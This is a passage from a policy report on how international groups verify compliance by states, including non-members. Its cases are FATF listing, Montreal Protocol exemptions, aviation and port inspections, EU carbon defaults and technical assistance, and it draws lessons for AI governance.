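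These data contain few governments that want to conceal something, because evaluation is voluntary and a state that declines to invite the experts is left out of every comparison. The 6-point gap therefore applies only to states that agreed to a check, and the gap among those that refused could be much larger. Coverage was also uneven by region, with just over half of the 108 evaluations in the WHO's African region and only two in the Americas.

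The experts' scores are not definitive either. Bishowkarma and colleagues acknowledge that no gold standard exists for measuring these capacities, and that earlier studies found no clear link between either set of scores and how countries fared in the COVID-19 pandemic. However, in *Are countries’ self-reported assessments of their capacity for infectious disease control reliable?*, Tsai and Tipayamongkholgul (2020) found that countries with higher self-scores controlled infectious disease better, even though some had implausibly claimed 100 on every item. But rich countries tend to have both better scores and less infectious disease, so wealth may explain this link as much as honest reporting does.

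### Can reporting improve conduct?

Even an inaccurate report could be useful if writing it led a government to behave better. States disagreed about this when they drafted the UN Convention against Torture in the early 1980s. Some wanted a committee with wide powers, arguing that self-policing "has not been entirely successful", while others resisted. The treaty they adopted relies heavily on self-reports, which each party submits periodically to a committee of independent experts. The committee questions the party's representatives and publishes its recommendations.

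In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, Creamer and Simmons (2019) present what they describe as the first systematic evaluation of how self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights. In a related article, *The Proof Is in the Process* (2019), they summarize the research as showing that reporting is associated with better human rights practices, contrary to earlier claims that it makes no difference.

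Creamer and Simmons attribute much of the effect of reporting to what happens inside the country. A report and the committee's response give civil society groups and others information they can use against their own government. Creamer and Simmons also argue that officials absorb the norms by taking part, ministries learn what they are missing, and the reviews help develop the law.

The association between reporting and less torture doesn't show that reporting reduces torture, because a government that already intends to reduce it may also report more diligently. The torture committee also questions states about their reports, so its record offers little support for a system like that of the Biological Weapons Convention, where a report may go unread. Domestic pressure also depends on people being free to use the information. Few people could hold a government to its report if it restricts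 the press or classifies most of what it knows about its AI programme.

### How much a clean report adds

A group can learn little from a state's report that it complies, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that 80 of 100 states comply with a standard and truthfully say so. If 70 per cent of the other 20 also claim to comply, 14 of the 94 reports of compliance are false. A state that reports compliance therefore has about an 85 per cent chance of complying, only five percentage points above the 80 per cent that the group could have assumed before reading any report.

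An outside check that catches 60 per cent of the false claims and never accuses an honest state would expose 8.4 of the 14 false reports on average, leaving 5.6. Of the 85.6 clean reports that remain, 80 would be true, or about 93 per cent. Even though it misses some false claims, the check adds more assurance than the report did.

The result depends heavily on how many states comply in the first place. The table keeps the other assumptions and changes only that one.

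| States that comply | Clean reports that are true | Clean reports that are true after the check |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85% | 93% |
| 50% | 59% | 78% |
| 20% | 26% | 47% |

If only a fifth of states comply, a report claiming compliance is still more likely to be false than true after it passes the check. This is a problem for any group dealing with states outside its agreement, because some of them stayed out to avoid following the rules.

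The assumption that the check never flags an honest state is also optimistic. Suppose it wrongly flags one honest report in ten. In the 80 per cent case, the reports that pass the check are hardly less reliable, at just under 93 per cent. But the check now flags 8 honest states along with the 8.4 dishonest ones, so almost half of its flags are wrong. A group could reasonably use such a check to decide where to look more closely, but not whom to punish.

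### What reports are good for

A report is most useful when it commits a government to a claim that somebody can test later. Suppose a government reports that its law requires developers to test frontier models for dangerous cyber abilities before release. If an incident later reveals that a company released a model without the test, the government has to admit that it did not enforce the law or that its report was wrong. A report that developers "act responsibly" would not force either admission. The same applies to the reports that AI companies file about themselves under the G7's Hiroshima process.

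Reports can also expose gaps in a state's laws, the subject on which lying is hardest. If a form requires the number and date of the relevant statute, a government that has no such statute has little choice but to leave the space blank. The 1540 matrix works this way, and it needs no access to the state's territory.

Reports also help to identify states that need assistance, because admissions of weakness are more credible than claims of strength. A government normally gains nothing by inventing a weakness, but if donors gave money on the basis of low scores, those scores would need an outside check too. Bishowkarma and colleagues found that self-scores and expert scores agreed better for states with average scores below 40 than for those between 40 and 80, though part of this may come from the scale, which leaves less room for disagreement near its ends.

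## How does a group evaluate a state that does not belong to it?

Most outside evaluations start from a state's own report and add evidence that the state did not select. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) has the most developed system of this kind for non-members, with a fixed schedule, a published method and a public list of states that do badly. Other regimes need less cooperation from the state. A port inspector can examine a ship without consulting its home government, and the European Union assigns an emissions figure to imported steel if the producer supplies none.

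### Choosing the state and the evaluators

A state outside the FATF accepts evaluation when it joins one of the nine regional bodies. That body then schedules the state's evaluation, much as the FATF schedules those of its own members. The current round began in 2024 and runs on a six-year cycle. The FATF sets the order of evaluations based on how long ago each country was last evaluated, how high its risks are, and how large its economy and financial sector are (FATF, 2022).

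Officials from other states in the region normally carry out the evaluation, though the International Monetary Fund or the World Bank can do it instead. The FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up* (2023) sets common rules, under which all evaluators are supposed to use the same or similar procedures. The regional bodies write their own versions of these procedures. ESAAMLG (2025), the body for eastern and southern Africa, revised its version to match the FATF's 2022 changes, and GIABA (2026), the West African body, issued a revised version in January 2026.

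Neighbours know the region, but they may be lenient with each other because each will be evaluated in turn. The FATF therefore brings in readers from outside the region. Any member or secretariat in the network, as well as the IMF and the World Bank, can object to a draft report that seems inconsistent with earlier ones.

### From questionnaire to report

The state first completes a questionnaire about its laws and institutions. It also sends evidence that they work and its own assessment of its risks. Evaluators apply the standard as it stood on the date the answers about the law were due. Under the procedures that the FATF (2024) updated in October 2024, that date is 1 March of the previous year for a report that the FATF discusses in June. If the standard changes after that date, the state has to meet the new version during follow-up.

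The evaluators then visit the country and meet officials and businesses. They may find that bank staff who are legally required to flag suspicious transactions do not know what counts as suspicious.

After the visit, the evaluators send the state a draft and it replies. Outside reviewers get three weeks to comment on a second draft, which the state can also dispute. The reviewers cannot change the text, but the evaluators must answer their substantive comments, and the state sees all the reviewers' comments. The evaluators and the state meet at least nine weeks before the plenary, the meeting of all delegations, to resolve what disagreements they can.

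The plenary usually discusses five to seven disputed issues over three or four hours. It can change the report only by consensus, and the adopted text represents the organization's judgment, not just the evaluators'. These details come from the FATF's procedures for its own members, which the regional bodies follow closely. These procedures give a state several chances to correct mistakes, but also to bargain over its ratings.

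### Laws on paper and laws in use

The report contains two sets of ratings. For technical compliance, the evaluators rate the state as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each of the 40 Recommendations. For effectiveness, they rate it as high, substantial, moderate or low on each of 11 outcomes, such as whether the authorities investigate and punish money laundering.

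Under the October 2024 procedures, any one of four results sends a state to the International Co-operation Review Group, the FATF body that handles the weakest systems:

- At least 15 Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant.
- The same poor ratings on at least three of six central Recommendations, which include the crimes of money laundering and terrorist financing, customer checks and reports of suspicious transactions.
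- At least nine of the 11 outcomes rated moderate or low, including at least two rated low.
- At least six of the 11 outcomes rated low.

A government therefore cannot avoid referral by copying a model law, because even a state with perfect statutes goes to the review group if six of its outcomes are rated low. Any delegation in the network can also nominate a state for review between evaluations if it has direct knowledge of a serious problem, such as a repeated failure to help foreign investigators.

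The FATF gives lighter treatment to states with better results. The best performers assess their own progress after three years, while experts examine the progress of those in the middle. The FATF thus trusts a state's self-assessment most when an earlier outside evaluation found that the state performed well.

### Easing the rules for the poorest states

Poor countries do very badly on the effectiveness tests. FATF President Giles Thomson said in October 2026 that evaluators had rated 84 per cent of assessed outcomes in the least developed countries as low, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. At that rate, an average country in the group would have about nine low ratings out of 11, and six are enough for referral.

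Since October 2024, the FATF has prioritized a referred state for active review only if it is an FATF member, is a high-income country with more than two banks, or has more than $10 billion in broad money (roughly, cash and bank deposits). Other referred states go into a pool that the FATF watches for signs of greater risk. The FATF (2024) expected the change to halve the number of low-capacity countries it would list in the new round.

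The FATF has described the rule for the least developed countries in two different ways. According to the announcement, such a country is not a priority unless the FATF agrees that it poses a significant risk. The procedures of the same month reverse this for a country above the $10 billion threshold, which goes into the pool only if the review group reaches consensus that it does *not* pose a significant risk. If delegations disagree, one dissenting delegation could keep a poor country out of active review under the first wording, but could keep it in active review under the second.

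Least developed countries that enter active review normally get two years to improve instead of one. In October 2026 the FATF plenary also agreed to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries, according to The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026). The standard is still the same for all countries.

### From the review group to the lists

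If a state stays out of the regional bodies or refuses to let them publish its report, the FATF treats that as grounds for referral. If the state has never had an evaluation, the FATF's secretariat can use credible public sources to describe its risks. The inquiry can therefore continue without the state's participation, but the state loses its chance to correct the evidence.

When a state is in active review, the most important recommendations in its report become a roadmap. The FATF can adjust a non-member's roadmap, and can even add actions that the regional body thought less urgent, whereas a member keeps the roadmap adopted with its report. After an observation period, usually 12 months, a regional group of experts judges how much the state has done.

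If these experts agree on a proposal, only a consensus in the plenary can change it. A listed state's allies therefore cannot protect it simply by objecting at the final meeting. Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's consensus rule, by contrast, a single objection could shield India.

The state may then go on one of two public lists. According to the FATF (2026), states under "increased monitoring", usually called the grey list, have committed to fix their weaknesses within agreed timeframes. The black list is for states with more serious deficiencies, and the FATF calls on other countries to protect themselves from these states. If a grey-listed state does too little, the FATF can move it to the black list, as it did with Myanmar in October 2022.

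The FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) showed 22 jurisdictions on the grey list in June 2026. On 30 October, the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco and added none, leaving 18. None of the 18 is an FATF member, although members can also be listed, as South Africa was until October 2025. Haiti, South Sudan and Yemen are still on the list because the easier criteria apply only to evaluations in the new round.

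The black list consists of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. According to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), the FATF asks for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on business with Myanmar. It has warned Myanmar that it could face countermeasures if it does not make progress by February 2027. Vietnam, which is on the grey list, has been given the same deadline, but the FATF has not specified what the next steps would be. Grey-listing does not require banks to apply stricter checks to every customer connected with the country, though many banks take the list into account.

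### How a state gets off the list

Côte d'Ivoire went through the whole process as a non-member. The FATF put it on the grey list on 25 October 2024, after finding weaknesses in its defences against illicit finance. The government agreed to an action plan covering supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. According to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026), the country tightened bank supervision, gave the authorities better access to information on who owns companies, and increased money laundering investigations and prosecutions.

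The FATF decided on 19 June 2026 that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed the plan. It then sent a team to check that the reforms were in use and likely to last, rather than relying on the country's reports. It removed the country from the list four months later. The FATF announced that Algeria and Namibia had left the list after similar visits in June.

A single visit can't show what a government will do after the pressure ends. The FATF therefore relies on regional bodies to monitor their member states after it removes them from its list, and delegations can nominate a state again if it repeals important laws or otherwise backtracks.

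### The ozone treaty's exemption for non-parties

The closest treaty precedent for verifying an outsider is Article 4 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It requires parties to ban trade in those chemicals with states that have not joined. The ban on imports of the main chemicals came first, in 1990, and the ban on exports followed in 1993.

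As an exception, paragraph 8 allows parties to trade with a non-party if a meeting of the parties determines that the non-party is "in full compliance" with the treaty's limits and trade rules, and if the non-party has submitted data to show this. Parties report the same kinds of data each year, on how much of each chemical they produce, import and export.

Under the provision, a state's conduct counts whether or not it has joined the agreement. The provision specifies the standard, the evidence and the body that decides. It is also consistent with the third-state rule, because a non-party need not send any data, although the trade ban stays in place if it doesn't.

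The parties made little use of the exemption. They applied it to Colombia at their 1992 meeting in Copenhagen, and Colombia joined the Protocol the following year. In 2003 they devised a similar arrangement for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), chemicals that do less damage to the ozone layer. Parties to the Protocol that had not yet accepted the amendments on HCFCs would have counted as non-parties for trade in those chemicals. The parties agreed to exempt such a state temporarily if it certified its compliance, supplied supporting data and declared that it intended to ratify the newest amendment.

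The last condition made the exemption a temporary measure for states that planned to join. The 2003 arrangement is therefore poor evidence that a group would keep trading with a state that meets the standard but never intends to accept the treaty. Neither case involved inspections. The parties relied on the state's own figures, and they could check some of these against their own records of trade with it, but not the figures for what it made and used at home.

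Paragraph 8 has had little use since every UN member joined the Protocol. Poorer countries had an extra reason to join because a fund paid their costs of compliance. The paragraph could matter again in 2033, when similar trade bans begin for states that have not accepted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of powerful greenhouse gases.

### Aviation: evaluating the regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits the government authority responsible for supervising a state's airlines, rather than the airlines themselves. The state answers a long questionnaire and supplies documents, and auditors visit to check its laws, its staffing, and how it licenses pilots and certifies airlines. ICAO then calculates what share of the requirements the state meets. If ICAO finds an immediate danger that the state fails to correct, it publishes a warning.

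Jurisdictional certification means certifying a state's regulation in this way instead of certifying each firm. Other countries then don't have to inspect every foreign airline, but they judge an airline partly by the quality of its government, so a careful airline can suffer because its regulator is weak. They can also accept a careless airline that a good regulator has missed.

Almost every state belongs to the ICAO, so its audits mostly check its own members. Since 1992, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has also assessed countries whose airlines fly to the United States, want to do so, or carry passengers under an American airline's flight code. An FAA team visits the foreign regulator and applies ICAO standards rather than American ones, so the country has already accepted the standards, though it never agreed to let the United States enforce them. The treaty that created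 the ICAO also requires states to recognize one another's certificates only if these meet its minimum standards.

A country that fails gets a Category 2 rating. Its airlines cannot start flying to the United States, and those already flying there cannot add services. When the FAA downgraded Mexico in May 2021, Mexican airlines kept their existing flights but could not expand until the FAA restored the rating in September 2023. American airlines also could not sell seats on Mexican carriers' flights under their own codes.

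The two systems can give different results for years. The ICAO published a warning about Thailand in June 2015 over how its authorities had certified airlines, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. The ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA restored the higher rating only in April 2025. These results may be consistent, since the warning concerned one grave defect, while the American rating covers the whole system of supervision. But a government that has met an international body's requirements may still have to satisfy its most important trading partner.

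### Ships and tax havens

Maritime inspectors can check a foreign ship without the cooperation of its flag state, the country in which it is registered. Under port State control, officials board foreign ships in their own ports, check their certificates and condition, and can detain them until the owners repair serious faults. MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, requires parties to give ships from non-parties "no more favourable treatment" than ships from parties, so registering a ship in a non-party state gives its owner no advantage in parties' ports.

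The evidence comes from the ship, so the flag state cannot prevent an inspection by refusing to cooperate. Inspectors learn only indirectly how well the flag state supervises its ships, but they can combine the results of many inspections. European port authorities and their partners in the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, an agreement on joint inspections, rank flags using three years of detentions and inspect ships under badly ranked flags more often. An AI group could test foreign models offered on its members' markets in much the same way. It would learn nothing about models that a developer uses only internally, just as port inspectors learn nothing about ships that never visit.

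The Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes checks whether countries can find out who owns companies and accounts, and whether they share this information with foreign tax authorities. It also reviews non-members that it considers relevant to its work, partly so that a financial centre cannot attract business by staying outside. The Forum invites the non-member to take part. If the non-member refuses, the Forum can review it using the information available. The European Union uses the Forum's ratings to help decide which countries to put on its list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions.

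### What to assume when there is no evidence

Any group that evaluates other states needs a rule for what to assume when a state provides no data. If the group assumes the best, a state has less reason to provide data the more it has to hide. The EU's carbon border charge deals with this problem by using a default emissions figure when data are missing.

The charge applies to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, and its full rules took effect on 1 January 2026. Importers must buy certificates for the greenhouse gases emitted in making the goods. They can use the foreign plant's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has confirmed them. Otherwise, for most goods, they must use a default value. The European Commission bases this value on the average for that product in the exporting country and adds a mark-up of 10 per cent for 2026, 20 per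 cent for 2027 and 30 per cent from 2028, except for fertilisers, where it adds 1 per cent. If a country has no reliable data, the default is based on the ten exporting countries with the highest emissions for that product.

Suppose a country has three steel plants of equal size that emit 1, 2 and 3 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel. The average is 2, so the default is 2.2 in 2026 and 2.6 from 2028. The cleanest plant's operator has a strong reason to admit a verifier. The middle plant's operator has a weak reason in 2026, which grows as the mark-up rises. The dirtiest plant's operator is better off not admitting one, even from 2028, because the default is still below the plant's true emissions.

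A default based on an average gives cleaner producers a reason to disclose but can leave the worst producers hidden. Raising the default to 3 would stop producers from gaining by staying silent, but it would also overcharge a clean plant that cannot afford a verifier. For AI, nobody has an average risk per model from which to calculate a default. A group could still set a rule without a number, for instance by treating a model as dangerous until somebody has tested it.

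The exporting government doesn't need to agree to any of this. The producer has to admit a verifier if it wants a better figure, but it has a commercial reason to do so. Port inspection has a similar advantage, because a shipowner who wants to use the port has to accept inspection. The other procedures depend on the outside government for their best evidence, so the quality of their results depends on how much reason that government has to cooperate.

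| Procedure | Evidence used | Consent needed | Consequence of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF and regional evaluations | Questionnaire, documents, visit | The state's, for the evaluation but not for the review that follows a refusal | Referral to the review group, possibly on public information, and a risk of listing |
| Montreal Protocol, Article 4(8) | The state's data on production and trade | The state's, to supply the data | The trade ban stays in place |
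| ICAO audit | Questionnaire, documents, visit | The state's | No trade penalty from the ICAO, but other states may doubt its certificates |
| US aviation assessment | Documents and a visit to the regulator | The state's, for the visit | Its airlines risk losing the chance to start or expand services |
| Port State control | The ship and its certificates | None from the flag state; the owner accepts inspection by using the port | Detention of the ship or denial of entry |
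| Tax-transparency review | Laws, records of cooperation, usually a visit | The state's, for full evidence but not for the review itself | A review based on the information available |
| EU carbon border charge | Verified emissions of the foreign plant | The producer's, not the state's | A default value, usually with a mark-up |

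## When does technical assistance lead to compliance?

Training and money can help a state comply when its government lacks trained inspectors, but they give a government little reason to stop a breach it benefits from. Evaluators can establish that a state falls short of a standard without learning which problem it has. Scholars have argued since the early 1990s about which is more common.

### The management theory and the enforcement theory

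Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states rarely break treaties on purpose. They give three other causes of violations. A treaty's text may be unclear, so two governments read it differently in good faith. A government may be unable to do what it promised. Or it may need more time, because changing an industry takes years and a check before the change is complete will find it falling short.

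A state's capacity matters most when a treaty tries to change what private firms do. Any state can refrain from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but to cut sulphur emissions it has to pass a law, write detailed rules, hire inspectors and make power stations obey. Even rich states struggle to regulate firms. UN inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, despite those countries' export controls.

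Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half of its members had fully reported their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main ozone-depleting chemicals it covered. An expert group found that most of the others were developing countries that could not report without technical help.

On this view, known as the management theory, punishment does not address the cause of most breaches. Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are costly, hard to organize and of doubtful effect. They treat states' general willingness to comply as a working assumption, because nobody can count every occasion on which states keep or break their word. They also accept that some governments sign human rights treaties with little intention of keeping them.

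Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, agree that states generally comply with treaties but doubt that this shows they are willing to comply, because states choose which treaties to write and avoid those they expect to break. Downs and colleagues compare these states to a school orchestra that makes few mistakes because it plays only easy pieces. They therefore look at the depth of cooperation, which is how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it.

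Enforcement theory holds that deeper treaties need stronger penalties. In one model, two states start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. As the cuts get larger, the gain from cheating grows faster than the shared benefit. To sustain a 5 per cent cut, each state must expect cheating to bring two periods of retaliation. Even the harshest threat, a permanent return to the old tariffs, can sustain a cut of only about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how states could comply almost perfectly with modest treaties and still be unable to sustain ambitious ones.

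### Telling the theories apart

Downs and colleagues propose two tests of the management theory. If it is right, many treaties should have achieved large changes with little enforcement, and most states that break treaties should be ones that misunderstood the rules or lacked the means to follow them.

In trade, the second test counts against the management theory. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the European Community subsidized its oilseed producers and the United States limited sugar imports. Both had competent officials and adopted these policies to protect domestic industries that wanted protection, which technical assistance would not have changed.

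The first test is less conclusive. Treaties signed around the end of the Cold War required deep cuts to American and Soviet nuclear forces but had no enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues discount them because the Soviet political system was collapsing, so the cuts might have happened anyway. They may be right, but a theory becomes hard to refute if its defenders can dismiss each counterexample by guessing what would have happened without the treaty.

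Both schools cite oil pollution from tankers as evidence. From 1954 to 1978 an international regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges were three to thirty times the legal limit or more. A new treaty then required tankers to have separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance became almost perfect, although the tanks were expensive and reduced the space for cargo. An inspector can see whether a tanker has the tanks, which supports the management theory's emphasis on clear and transparent rules. But port authorities could also detain a tanker without the right certificate, which would cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because the rule was easy to check, authorities could use this penalty, so the case gives little reason to prefer either theory.

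A better test of assistance would compare states that received help with similar states that did not, under the same demanding rule and penalties. No large international regime has run such a test. The Montreal Protocol's fund has at least paid for compliance in many countries for more than three decades.

### The Multilateral Fund

Industrialized parties to the Montreal Protocol pay into the Multilateral Fund, and developing countries apply to it for grants. An Executive Committee with seven members from each group approves the spending. Chayes and Chayes describe the Protocol as the first treaty under which parties agreed to pay a significant part of developing countries' extra costs of compliance.

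The Fund covers only these extra, or "incremental", costs. If a refrigerator factory needs new equipment to use a safer gas, the Fund can pay for the equipment but not for expanding the factory. The Fund excludes foreign-owned firms, so the Protocol's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel deducts 15 per cent from its estimates for manufacturing (TEAP 2026). The Fund also pays for national ozone offices and for training customs officers and refrigeration technicians, which builds part of the administration that Chayes and Chayes found missing.

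In its early years the Fund mostly paid for separate projects, such as converting one factory. It later moved to agreements lasting several years, in which a government accepts a national limit for each year and receives its grant in instalments. To get the next instalment, the government has to show, using its reported data and often an independent verification, that it kept to the limits. If it did not, the committee can reduce the grant.

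The final instalment of funding for a plan to phase out HCFCs, which replaced CFCs, must include 10 per cent of the plan's money for servicing refrigeration equipment. Governments that want money for a complete phase-out must describe the laws that will keep any remaining use within the treaty's limits from 2030 to 2040.

The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that donors had pledged $5.14 billion by the end of 2025 and the Fund had disbursed $3.90 billion. Disbursements averaged about $110 million a year, and the programme has reached 144 countries. The Fund credits itself with ending the production and consumption of 510,094 tonnes of ozone-depleting chemicals, weighted by how much damage each does to ozone. Countries that use large amounts of these chemicals received more than ten times as much money as those that use little.

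### How much was due to the money

The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group that often criticizes the Fund, acknowledges that developing countries have eliminated CFCs and are ahead of the required cuts in HCFCs (EIA, 2025). It is harder to say how much of this the Fund caused, because substitutes became available and the Protocol also banned trade with non-parties. A developing country that stayed outside therefore risked losing its supplies as well as its grant.

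Downs and colleagues go further and call the Protocol shallow, because states made most of their cuts in CFC emissions before ratifying it. But that objection applies best to the first cuts, which fell mainly on industrialized states. The parties agreed in 1987 to halve CFC consumption and in 1990 to end it. The New Indian Express' *Climate action whose time is here* reports that Mostafa Tolba, the former UN environment chief who helped negotiate the treaty, called it a "start and strengthen" agreement. Developing countries made most of their cuts after the parties strengthened it, with the Fund paying. Their record is good evidence that assistance can accompany deep commitments, but it cannot show that assistance would have been enough without the trade ban.

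The Kigali Amendment of 2016, which extends the Protocol to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), shows how far the offer of money can influence states that have not accepted a new commitment. For early HFC projects, the Fund accepted a government's letter saying that it intended to ratify, but withheld further money until it ratified. allAfrica's *Rwanda* reports that 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties have ratified. The other 22 include Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan, where war or political upheaval may matter more than the cost of refrigerants, and Qatar and Monaco, which can afford to comply. A larger grant would probably do little to bring in either group.

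The results also depend on the data. EIA is concerned that HCFC production in developing countries has exceeded consumption every year since 2014. The difference could be exports or stocks, but it could also include unreported use. KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026) describes a mismatch between countries' reports of the gas HFC-23 and estimates from atmospheric measurements. If a grant depends on reported figures, a government has a financial reason to report good ones.

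The Multilateral Fund has responded by setting aside $9.25 million for three pilot projects in regional atmospheric monitoring. The projects would give the host countries scientific equipment and skills, and give all parties evidence that does not come from a government's own reports.

Donors are now offering less. In November 2026 the parties agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027–2029, including $360 million in new contributions, compared with $965 million and about $526 million for the previous three years. TEAP had estimated in May that developing countries would need between $1.28 billion and $1.76 billion. EIA complained in 2025 that the Fund still had plenty of unspent money, so the smaller budget may not immediately stop projects. A lasting shortfall would test the management theory by showing whether governments keep making expensive cuts when others no longer cover the cost.

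### Assistance under Resolution 1540 and FATF review

The Security Council's 1540 Committee, which also handles states' reports on their controls over weapons of mass destruction, has no comparable fund. A state that wants help describes what it needs, such as equipment to detect nuclear material at a border. The committee passes the request to governments and organizations that have offered assistance, and each decides whether to take it up. Resolution 1540 invites states to help but does not oblige them to.

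Under this arrangement, donors can choose which countries and subjects to support, and a state that requests help may wait indefinitely for a response. Unlike the Multilateral Fund, the committee does not link assistance to agreed annual targets. The number of requests that find a donor would therefore be a poor measure of compliance. A single workshop could count as a match even if it never led customs officers to stop a shipment.

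Each state under review by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) receives an action plan with targets. The International Monetary Fund, the World Bank and individual governments help these states draft laws and train investigators. The FATF then checks the reforms, as it did in Côte d'Ivoire before removing the country from the grey list.

A state's removal from the list after such help does not show that the help worked, since the state also risked losing business with foreign banks. Donors may also prefer to help governments that were already keen to reform. An evaluation would need to compare states with similar weaknesses and deadlines but different amounts of help, and check several years later whether prosecutors still used the new laws. The threat of listing also has limits. The very low effectiveness ratings of the least developed countries suggest that many of them lack trained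 staff, which listing does not provide.

### When help is enough

Assistance works best when a government lacks the means to comply but has little to gain from non-compliance. If it has more to gain, the grant needed can rise quickly, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose testing AI models would cost a government $20 million a year, and it values the added safety at $15 million. Any grant above $5 million makes testing worthwhile. If the commitment would also delay a domestic company's most advanced model, and the government values that loss at $500 million a year, the grant would have to exceed $505 million, and donors would in effect be paying a competitor to slow down.

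Even where the obstacle is a lack of capacity, donors need to pay for steps they can check. If they pay everything at the start, the government can take the money and do little. Instalments reduce this risk, but the donor's leverage shrinks as the grant is paid out. A donor that has paid $9 million of a $10 million grant can withhold only $1 million. If the last step costs the government $2 million and brings it no other benefit, the government has no financial reason to take it. The Multilateral Fund's requirement that governments describe their future laws partly addresses this problem, because a law can outlast the grant.

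The help also has to be something the state wants and cannot easily get elsewhere. A government will not accept intrusive checks in exchange for a short course or a free manual. This condition is easy to overlook in AI, where donors often publish their best tools.

### What governments lack for AI

Few studies establish what governments would need to oversee frontier AI. Fathom's *What makes a country ready to govern AI?* (2026) draws on more than 50 interviews with officials, industry figures and others in Australia, Brussels, Canada, France, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Fathom, an American non-profit that promotes independent checks on AI, concluded that readiness follows a consistent enough pattern to be assessed across jurisdictions. If so, donors could measure a state's readiness before and after helping it. But all six places are rich, so the interviews are weak evidence of what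 poorer states need.

UNESCO offers governments an AI readiness assessment, but its scope, which includes ethics and regulation, is much broader than testing frontier models. The World Internet Conference lists differences in both governance capacity and priorities among the obstacles to international cooperation on AI safety. Training can reduce a gap in capacity, but it will not persuade a government that would rather have its few specialists work on using AI in hospitals than test foreign models for dangerous abilities.

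In 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a China-sponsored resolution on AI capacity-building, and the Secretary-General has since reported on voluntary financing for such work. A voluntary scheme could easily be more like Resolution 1540, where donors pick the projects they like, than the Multilateral Fund, which has an agreed budget and annual targets.

An agreeing group could offer four main kinds of help, which differ in how much influence they would give it:

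| Help | What the recipient gains | How far donors can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Training for a national AI safety institute, a public body that tests models | Staff who can run and interpret tests | Hardly at all once staff have the skills |
| Shared evaluation tools | Ready-made software and methods | Not at all if the tools are public |
| Monitoring as a service | Test results and warnings about models in use there | Easily |
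| Access to compute or advanced models | Resources for research, public services and testing | Easily if access is through the donor's servers |

The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute has released its Inspect testing software free of charge. Anyone can use it, so access to it can't serve as a reward for accepting commitments. Free release may still be the better policy if the aim is only to get more people to test models well.

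Monitoring as a service is the form of assistance most similar to the atmospheric stations. The group could test the AI models most widely used in a non-member state and warn its government of serious faults, in return for reports of local incidents.

Compute is probably the most attractive offer, since many governments want it for reasons unrelated to safety. The group could release it in stages. It might provide a small amount when the state passes a testing law, more when its institute has trained staff, and more again when the institute repeats a test whose result the group already knows. The last step would be hard to fake if the institute did not know the result in advance.

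These offers suit states that have no frontier developer. States that host large data centres are a harder case because, although they may lack inspectors, they may also earn money from customers who chose them because nobody inspects. Such help is nearly irrelevant to the United States and China. Both have the money and the experts, and their objections concern who makes the rules and what they might lose by accepting limits.

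### When help with testing spreads dangerous abilities

To find out whether a model can help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, evaluators have to ask it for that help and judge the answer. They may work with a version that has fewer safeguards, and they learn techniques for drawing out abilities ordinary users don't see. A government could use the same techniques, questions and staff for an attack. Chips used to test a model can also help train one.

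Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s after India gave an assurance that it would be used peacefully. Canada had no inspectors to enforce that assurance, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test.

AI researchers have proposed keeping the most dangerous materials with the developer or donor and letting outsiders use them remotely, an arrangement known as structured access. The model stays on the developer's servers, where staff can record what outside evaluators do and end their access. Donors could handle test materials similarly, sharing general software and training widely while keeping detailed questions about pathogens or attack methods in a few secure facilities. Donors could also provide compute through a cloud service instead of shipping chips, so that they can see large training runs and stop them.

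These safeguards also make the help less useful. An institute that sees only a summary of the results has to trust the group that ran the test, even though the training was partly meant to help the institute judge independently. A government that objects to foreign control of technology may refuse compute that a foreign company can switch off. The group could widen access as the recipient improves its security, but it would need a way to check that security before handing over anything it could not take back.

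## Do blacklists and trade restrictions make non-members comply?

Help has little effect on a government that profits from staying outside an agreement, so groups of states have also tried to penalize non-members. Blacklists and threats of sanctions have led many states with small or medium-sized economies to change their laws. The evidence that these states also changed their conduct is weaker, and the main studies do not cover a state that leads the regulated field.

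### The outsider's decision

A government can compare what it would lose by refusing to comply with what it would lose by complying. Let p be the chance that the group discovers non-compliance and acts on it, and L the loss from exclusion if it does. Let A be the value of any help that depends on compliance, and C the cost of complying, including any advantage the state gives up. The state does better by complying if:

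pL + A > C

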